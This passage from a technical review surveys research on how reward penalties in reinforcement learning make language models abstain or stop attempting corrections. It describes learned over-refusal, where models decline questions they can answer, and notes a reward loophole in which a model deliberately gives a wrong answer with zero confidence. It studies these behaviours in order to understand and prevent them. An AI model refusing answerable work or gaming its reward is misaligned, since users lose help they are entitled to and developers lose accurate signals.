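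Most of the tests used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on GSM8K. ReVISE reached 28.1%, compared with 22.1% after supervised training on the dataset's solutions and 26.2% after further training on the model's own right answers. Combining ReVISE's two training stages into one gave only 22.6%. Training in two stages also made the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, it was more confident in the right one 76% of the time, compared with 71% after single-stage training and 50% by chance. The second stage reduced this ability slightly, so learning to correct seems to interfere a little with learning to judge. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues train PAG's solving and judging together and need no warm-up stage.

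ReVISE scored 10.3 points lower when it was trained only to imitate the chosen responses, without the DPO loss. The rejected responses made the wrong decision about whether to revise, and the model seems to have learned a lot from them. Their effect was much larger than that of rejected responses in most of the experiments on ordinary preference pairs. This is a little surprising, because imitating one of the two possible deciding tokens already makes the other less likely. A probable reason is that the deciding token is a tiny part of the text the model imitates, whereas DPO concentrates on whatever differs between the two responses.

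Lee, Oh and colleagues also compared refining an answer with keeping it or starting again. When the model's output called for a refinement, they let it refine, made it keep its first answer, or had it write a new one without seeing the first. Refining worked best on both GSM8K and MATH. The comparison with starting again is slightly biased towards refining, because the new answers were randomly sampled while the refinements always used the most likely tokens. The paper doesn't report recoveries and harmful flips separately, or how the decision to refine varied with difficulty.

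*BOUND* (Niu, Zhao et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to models that answer questions through a series of searches. At each step, the model can continue searching, change direction or answer. A stronger model reviews the steps and builds preference pairs from them. If the final answer was wrong, the reviewer looks for steps that were mistaken given the information available at the time, and pairs each with a better step. Reasonable steps in a failed attempt produce no pairs, so the model isn't penalised for every step before a wrong answer.

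If a search ended well, the chosen response is the first answer that the evidence supports. The reviewer writes the rejected response, a further search that sounds sensible but isn't needed. These pairs penalise only unnecessary searches, not failed attempts to find missing evidence. Both responses follow the same question, history and evidence, so the model can learn to stop based on what it has found.

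Niu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,424 pairs of both kinds. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, accuracy rose from 14.9% to 29.6%. Training the model to imitate the stronger model's complete searches instead raised accuracy to 24.8%. With the pairs, the share of relevant documents the model retrieved rose from 14.0% to 32.1%, but it should have fallen if they had taught the model to stop early everywhere.

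That is a good sign that a model can learn from rejected searches without becoming reluctant to search. But Niu and colleagues didn't test BOUND without the stopping pairs or report how many searches the model made, so the corrections may have outweighed any reluctance those pairs caused. Removing the examples of changing direction lowered accuracy to 21.2%, which suggests much of the gain came from learning how to recover from a bad search. BOUND also has no pairs in which giving up is preferred to another attempt at finding missing evidence, which would be a closer parallel to penalising failed corrections.

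## Do penalties for failure make models give up on hard problems?

Under SCR's reward, a model that tries to repair a wrong draft and fails scores lower than one that leaves the draft alone. Han and colleagues didn't report how many hard corrections their model missed as a result. The closest behavior that researchers have measured well is abstention, where a model can say "I don't know" instead of answering. In both cases, the model can avoid a penalty by not trying, but it then misses problems it would have solved.

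Keeping a draft is not fully analogous to abstaining, because the model still submits an answer, which may be wrong. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that knows its draft is wrong loses nothing by attempting a correction, however unlikely it is to succeed. The abstention results therefore apply most directly to rewards like SCR's, which make a failed revision worse than no revision.

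### The rule and its threshold

The usual rule gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns $p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is better than abstaining when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 50% when $\lambda$ is 1, 80% when it is 4 and 91% when it is 10.

SCR's reward has the same form when the draft is wrong. The penalty for a failed repair is a third of the reward for a successful one, so $\lambda$ is one third and the threshold is the 25% found earlier.

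A model that followed this rule perfectly would still give up on hard problems, because $p$ is low for them. It is harder to tell whether trained models give up on more problems than the rule warrants.

### Reinforced Hesitation

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) first tried just telling models about the penalty for wrong answers. They gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, allowed them to abstain, and announced penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

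They then built the penalty into training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out who always lies and who always tells the truth. About two thirds of the puzzles were easy and one third hard. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and trained a separate model for each of six values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 20.

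| λ | Threshold | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Almost never abstained and got about 15% wrong |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 50%, 67% and 83% | Abstained on roughly 5–15% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, with under 2% wrong |
| 10 | 91% | Abstained on about 10% of easy puzzles and over 95% of hard ones, with under 1% wrong |
| 20 | 95% | Abstained on everything |

For most of these values, the models declined far more hard puzzles than easy ones. The model with a $\lambda$ of 10 was abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles by step 80, but it went back to answering most of them by step 300.

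The rule does not fully explain the result for a $\lambda$ of 20. When Mohamadi and colleagues used this harsher penalty to score the model trained with a $\lambda$ of 10, it averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, while abstaining on everything earns 0. The same small model could therefore have done better by answering some puzzles, but training with a $\lambda$ of 20 did not teach it to. Part of the reason may be an extra penalty of $0.5\lambda$ for badly formatted answers, which included any that ran past 4,096 tokens. At a $\lambda$ of 20, an answer that exceeded this limit lost 10 points.

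The models could also solve many of the puzzles they declined. On a single try, the model trained with a $\lambda$ of 1 solved 77.5% of puzzles and abstained on 19.5%. When the researchers asked again after each "I don't know", up to 64 times in all, it solved 92.5%, compared with 84% for the model trained without a penalty, although wrong answers also became more common. Much of the loss from the penalty was due to the model being less willing to answer on a given try, so a test with one try per problem would have understated what it could do.

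On the two hardest levels of MATH, Qwen3.5-4B gave up little under a mild penalty and a great deal under a heavy one:

| λ | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

With a $\lambda$ of 1, the model lost about one point of right answers and avoided five points of wrong ones. With a $\lambda$ of 10, it lost about 26 points of right answers and avoided fewer than nine points of wrong ones. The second tradeoff is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, but a developer who cared mainly about solving problems would want to avoid it.

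### When the pull to answer disappears

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can end up refusing questions it can answer. Suppose a model answers with probability $P=\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a score that training adjusts. Answering a question with success chance $q$ earns $m=q-\lambda(1-q)$ on average. Training also pulls the model back towards the reference model, where the score was $v_0$, with strength $\beta$. Together, the two forces move $v$ in proportion to

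$$P(1-P)\,\big[\,m-\beta(v-v_0)\,\big]$$

The softmax update multiplies the reward by a factor that is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. The same factor multiplies the pull towards the reference model, so both become very weak once the model has almost stopped answering. The pull may therefore fail to stop the extreme drift that a developer might expect it to prevent.

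With a separate $v$ for each question, this would do little harm, because $m$ has the right sign for each one. But real models use the same parameters for all questions. Che and colleagues simulate a mixture in which the chance of success is 90% on half the questions and 20% on the other half. At a $\lambda$ of 4.5, the threshold is 82%. Answering earns an average of +0.45 on the first kind and −3.4 on the second, or −1.48 overall. If the model can only roughly tell the two kinds apart, the large losses reduce its willingness to answer both. With a $\lambda$ of 1, answering earns +0.8 and −0.6, the overall average is positive, and the collapse doesn't happen.

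The proof of collapse assumes that answering every question loses points on average, that the questions share a limited signal of confidence, and that abstaining is something the model chooses during training. During the collapse, the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops losing points, so a developer watching the reward would see steady improvement.

In an experiment on short factual questions, penalties on hard questions made Qwen2.5-1.5B refuse easy ones. The model's first token was restricted to a choice between answering and refusing. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control that differed only in removing the reward signal from the hard questions, the median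 stayed at 1.000.

At the end of training, the measured gradient from the reward was zero and the pull towards the reference model was below $2\times10^{-10}$. In the control, the reward gradient was 108. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 more. It then recovered on most of the questions, so collapse isn't always permanent. Che and colleagues built the training mixture to meet their first condition, so the results are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but we can't infer much from them about how often it occurs in practice.

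#### GRPO can change the penalty

GRPO can cancel the effect of $\lambda$ when answers become rare. If one attempt in a group of eight answers and the other seven abstain, dividing by the standard deviation gives the lone answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The effective penalty is then 1, and the effective threshold is 50%. At a $\lambda$ of 4.5, training would encourage the model to answer questions with success chances between 50% and 82%, although the rule is to abstain below 82%.

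With a mild penalty, the success chance a correction needs rises instead. SCR's $\lambda$ of one third is meant to allow any correction with a success chance above 25%. But if revisions of wrong drafts became so rare that a group seldom contained more than one, GRPO would discourage every correction with a success chance below 50%.

#### Reporting confidence instead

Che and colleagues propose to fix this by making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence $c$. After training, the developer decides how much confidence an answer needs. The model earns $1-(Y-c)^2$ for its report, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it scores best on average by reporting its confidence honestly. Correct answers also need a separate reward with a weight above 1. Without it, a model could raise its score on a hard question by giving an answer it knew to be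 wrong and reporting zero confidence.

With this training, the small model's confidence was high enough to answer about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. Che and colleagues measured that confidence with a linear probe on the model's internal state, so they haven't shown that confidence stated in words would work as well.

### Groups that contain only failures

Models may also learn to give up from groups in which no attempt succeeds. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the groups that determine how often a model abstains contained only wrong answers and abstentions. When a wrong answer scores less than an abstention, training on such a group makes abstaining more likely, much as SCR's reward favours stopping when every repair fails.

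They call the result an "abstention trap". These are their results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The penalised model gave fewer right answers than the untrained one, and it abstained more than its own reward justified. Its right answers minus its wrong answers came to 23.4 per hundred questions, while KARL answered more questions and scored 26.0. The penalty had a stronger effect on Qwen2.5-7B, which abstained on 83.0% of questions and answered only 11.9% correctly.

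KARL first trains on part of the data with a right-or-wrong reward, so that the model can learn to answer before it learns to abstain. Later, abstaining gets a reward of +1 if every answer in the group of attempts was wrong, and −1 if any was right. This discourages the model from giving up on problems it solves fairly often. But if it solves a problem one time in twenty, eight attempts will all fail about 66% of the time, so KARL would often reward it for giving up on problems it can occasionally solve.

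A penalty of 1 doesn't always cause a collapse. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with the same three rewards, once as they were and once with an adjustment that encourages abstention on questions where most attempts fail and discourages it where most succeed. Neither run led to runaway refusal, and average accuracy was 72.7% without the adjustment and 72.6% with it. However, both runs lasted only 20 steps, and the adjustment improved the quality of abstention only slightly.

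Che and colleagues suggest that the training questions in such studies may not have met their first condition. The figures in *KARL* fit this explanation. Before training, Llama correctly answered 41% of the questions it attempted and Qwen 34%, so at a $\lambda$ of 1 both would have lost points by answering everything. Mohamadi and colleagues' MATH model could reach about 89%, so the penalty could be much larger before answering everything lost points.

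### Attempts that stop before skill arrives

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, also account for the model's growing skill. They study models that must finish within a fixed number of tokens and can avoid a wrong answer by running out of tokens. Submitting no answer scores 0, so it works like abstention even if the model never says "I don't know".

Suppose a model gets a problem right 5% of the time, gets it wrong 45% of the time and submits nothing the other 50%. About 66% of its groups of eight attempts will then contain both wrong and missing answers but no right ones. In each of these groups, the penalty trains the model not to submit an answer.

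Meanwhile, the model can get better at the problem only by attempting it. Chen and Li write $a$ for the chance that it makes an attempt and $q$ for the chance that an attempt succeeds, and let them change over time as

$$\dot a=a(1-a)\,\big[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda\big],\qquad \dot q=\kappa\,(1+\lambda)\,a\,q(1-q)$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how fast skill grows relative to willingness. Attempts decline while $q$ is below the threshold, and skill grows more slowly as attempts decline. Attempts die out if skill starts below the threshold $q_c=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and

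$$q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{q_0}+(1-q_c)\ln\frac{1-q_c}{1-q_0}\;\ge\;-\kappa\ln(1-a_0)$$

where $q_0$ and $a_0$ are the starting values. The left side measures how far skill has to climb, and the right side is larger when the model starts out attempting more often. With a $\lambda$ of 1, a $\kappa$ of 0.5 and a starting skill of 20%, the model has to attempt more than 36% of the time to survive. If it starts at 25%, attempts vanish with skill stuck at about 31%. If it starts at 50%, both attempts and skill eventually reach 100%. Without a penalty they always do.

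Chen and Li trained Qwen3-8B on 400 mathematics problems from the DAPO collection and tested it on other DAPO problems and on the harder Omni-MATH. They limited the model to about 4,000 tokens and used a prompt to cut off its thinking in time for it to write an answer.

| Training | DAPO: right | Wrong | No valid answer | Omni-MATH: right | Wrong | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 10.6% | 60.8% | 22.7% | 18.7% | 58.6% |
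| Right-or-wrong reward | 41.4% | 18.9% | 39.7% | 29.3% | 30.3% | 40.3% |
| λ = 0.25 | 33.8% | 15.6% | 50.6% | 23.0% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| λ = 1 | 29.4% | 10.2% | 60.4% | 25.0% | 19.7% | 55.3% |

On DAPO, a penalty of 1 eliminated nearly all of the improvement in right answers. The penalised model was trained to maximise right answers minus wrong ones, but it scored 19.2 points on that measure, against 22.5 for the model trained without a penalty. On Omni-MATH, the penalised model scored higher, with 5.3 against −1.0.

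The model trained with a $\lambda$ of 1 still submitted answers about as often as the untrained one. The right-or-wrong reward increased that rate, so the penalty seems to have prevented an increase rather than caused a collapse. Training lasted only 50 updates, and each penalised version had only one run.

Chen and Li's fix, like Che and colleagues', leaves the decision to submit an answer until after training. They train the solver with a right-or-wrong reward and freeze it. For each answer, they measure how unlikely the tokens were under the model, counting only the least likely tenth. They withhold answers above a cutoff, which they choose using problems with known solutions. On DAPO, this left 33.9% right and 7.1% wrong, with more right and fewer wrong answers than the penalised model. On Omni-MATH, it cut wrong answers to 5.8%, but right answers fell to 16.7%.

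### Learning to fail gracefully

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the safe option can be a refusal or an action such as undoing a change. Success earns 1, the safe option earns $c$ and an error earns 0. This is the same rule on a different scale, with $\lambda=c/(1-c)$, so an attempt has a higher expected reward than the safe option when its chance of success is above $c$.

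In a maze game, the player could head for the goal or retreat to an easily reached safe square. With $c$ at 0.4, programs trained with either GRPO or a simpler relative called RLOO soon retreated every time. With RLOO, the program always retreated when $c$ was 0.3 or higher, and stopped retreating entirely at 0.1. The language model Qwen3-1.7B also learned to abstain on every mathematics problem in its training set when $c$ was 0.4.

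Arora and colleagues also trace this to updates that shrink as one outcome becomes nearly certain. Instead of the average reward, they maximise

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the chance of success and $p_E$ the chance of an error. The slope of $\log p_S$ is the slope of $p_S$ divided by $p_S$, so the rarer success becomes, the more each success counts.

This also changes which behaviour is best. For a problem on which attempts succeed with a fixed chance $q$, setting the slope to zero gives an ideal attempt rate of

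$$a=\min\left(1,\;\frac{1-c}{1-q}\right)$$

The model should always try if its chance of success, $q$, is at least $c$, as under the original rule. If $q$ is below $c$, it should try less often but never stop trying altogether. With a $c$ of 0.4 and a success chance of 10%, the original rule favours never trying, while the new objective favours trying two thirds of the time.

That protection holds only if some attempts during training succeed. When a group contains only errors and fallbacks, the method makes the fallback more likely, much as the ordinary penalty does. A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts will have no success in 92% of groups of eight, even if it tries every time.

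The new objective prevented collapse in all three settings that Arora and colleagues tested. On AIME problems, its most cautious configuration cut Qwen3-4B's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by 3.1 points. The model had learned to decline a further 73% of problems, nearly all of which it would have got wrong.

In Minesweeper, rewarding the fallback even improved success. The model earned the full reward for clearing the board and $c$ for surviving without finishing. With a $c$ of 0.5, it cleared 77.4% of boards and hit a mine on 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% without a fallback reward. RLOO with the same $c$ never cleared a board. Arora and colleagues suspect that playing safely keeps the game in positions from which the model can still win. Revising a draft over several rounds might work similarly if careful early changes preserve what is already right, but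 a model that revises only once has no later round in which to succeed.

### Leaving early failures free

Another way to keep models trying is not to charge for early failures. Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model between one and five attempts at each mathematics problem. After a wrong answer, they told it so and let it try again. A right answer on any attempt earned the full +1, with no discount for the attempts it had used. Wrong answers scored −0.5, but they describe early attempts as free of penalty. (Their general formula adds up the rewards for all attempts, which would charge for each failure.)

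Averaged over five benchmarks, the model's accuracy rose from 45.6% on the first attempt to 52.5% with a second, which means it corrected about 13% of its wrong answers. A model trained on single attempts went from 42.3% to 43.2%, correcting about 2%.

The missing penalty can't fully explain the result, because only the first model had practised making second attempts. It was also told when its answer was wrong. Chung and colleagues contrast this with SCoRe, where the model isn't told whether its draft was right and so has a strong incentive to repeat it. When an answer has already been marked wrong, as in Liu and colleagues' "try again" training, repeating it earns no reward. The result shows that models can learn to use a failed attempt in the easiest case for revision, where there is nothing to gain by repeating it.

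### Favouring rare successes

Risk-sensitive training changes how much rare successes count. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward with

$$\frac{1}{b}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{b\,r}\big]$$

This approaches the ordinary average as $b$ goes to zero and the best reward the model can get as $b$ grows. The resulting method is RS-GRPO.

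In a toy version, a program chose among 100 actions. It started out strongly favouring one that earned 0.6, although another earned 1. With ordinary training it kept choosing the first, while with a $b$ of 4 or more it found the better one. A model that has settled on copying decent drafts may similarly be missing a better strategy.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the method mostly changes how much each problem counts. These are the advantages in a group of eight, without dividing by the standard deviation:

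| | Ordinary: right | Ordinary: wrong | b = 2: right | b = 2: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight right | +0.88 | −0.13 | +1.55 | −0.22 |
| Seven of eight right | +0.13 | −0.88 | +0.06 | −0.42 |

The hard problem now counts for almost twice as much and the easy one for about half as much. But failures on the hard problem also get a larger penalty.

If the model could also abstain, the choice of objective would affect when it should answer. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. To maximise the average reward, the model should answer when its chance of success is above 50%. Under the risk-sensitive objective with a $b$ of 2, that threshold drops to 12%. This follows from the formula, but Jiang, Huang and colleagues didn't test it, since they trained only with right-or-wrong rewards.

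Their results on six mathematics benchmarks show the benefit mainly when a model gets many tries:

| Average pass@1 and pass@32 | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7, 30.5 | 21.4, 37.5 | 21.3, 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9, 28.7 | 26.6, 45.3 | 28.6, 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8, 38.4 | 27.7, 48.1 | 30.3, 53.1 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 8% of problems went from never solved under GRPO to solved up to 40% of the time, and 3% went the other way. The model also began to make occasional mistakes on a few problems it had always solved. Given hundreds of tries, two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, still did no better than before training, so favouring rare successes doesn't always preserve the full range of what a model could do.

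#### Why a risk-averse method also explores

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) recommend the opposite attitude to risk in *RiskPO* and also report wider exploration. The disagreement is largely over what "risk" refers to. RS-GRPO favours rare successes among several attempts at one problem. RiskPO groups answers to different problems into bundles, with five answers per bundle in the best version, and adds up the scores in each. It gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring fifth of bundles and ignores differences among the highest-scoring fifth. This aversion to low scores gives more weight to problems the model fails, so both methods shift training towards hard problems.

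Bundling also lets a question affect training when every attempt at it fails. In that case, the published formula gives no bundle a positive advantage, so training makes those wrong answers less likely, whereas plain GRPO would neither reward nor penalize them. This can shift probability to other answers, as in Zhu and colleagues' training on penalties alone.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the same formula also gives no positive advantages to a risk-seeking version, which puts extra weight on the highest-scoring bundles. When Ren and colleagues tested such a version, its entropy fell sharply. They argue that entropy falls when training keeps reinforcing answers that are already likely, and that ignoring the best bundles avoids much of this. Their proof assumes that a model is especially confident both on easy problems, which it gets right, and on hard ones, which it gets wrong.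 They found roughly this pattern in the model they checked.

RiskPO averaged 46.7% pass@1 on six hard mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO, the refinement of GRPO that Tang and colleagues used. On two of the benchmarks, RiskPO's lead over GRPO grew with the number of tries.

### What should carry over to revision

The calculation for groups containing only failures should apply to any reward that scores a failed correction below an unrevised wrong draft. Such groups will be common on hard problems, and each one will make the model less likely to attempt a correction. As in Chen and Li's work, the outcome should depend on whether the model gets better at correcting before it stops trying.

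If the reward depends only on final accuracy, a failed attempt to repair a wrong draft scores the same as leaving it alone, so this pressure disappears. Revisions that make right drafts wrong could still cause a collapse through Che and colleagues' mechanism. The equivalent of their first condition is that revising every draft lowers accuracy on average, as it did for Gemini before SCoRe. If a model like that can only roughly tell its wrong drafts from its right ones, losses on the right ones could make it stop revising both. The pull towards the reference model would then fade as the model became nearly certain to copy its drafts unchanged. This would explain some of the behaviour collapse that Kumar and colleagues saw, but Che and colleagues' proof covers a single choice to answer or abstain, and a model's choice to revise is spread over many tokens.

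The size of the effect needs a direct test. "I don't know" is one short phrase that earns the same reward on every question, while a copied draft differs from question to question and earns a reward only if it is right. The gains from multiple attempts, logarithmic objectives and risk-sensitive training were also measured on ordinary problem-solving. None of these studies measured whether the model made larger or bolder changes to a draft.

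A comparison of models trained with and without penalties for failed revisions could also use forced answers, as Che and colleagues did. Researchers could first let each model choose whether to keep a wrong draft, then require a new solution. If the penalised model chose to revise fewer drafts on hard problems than the other model, but corrected just as many when required to revise, the penalty would have made it less likely to attempt a correction without reducing its ability to make one.
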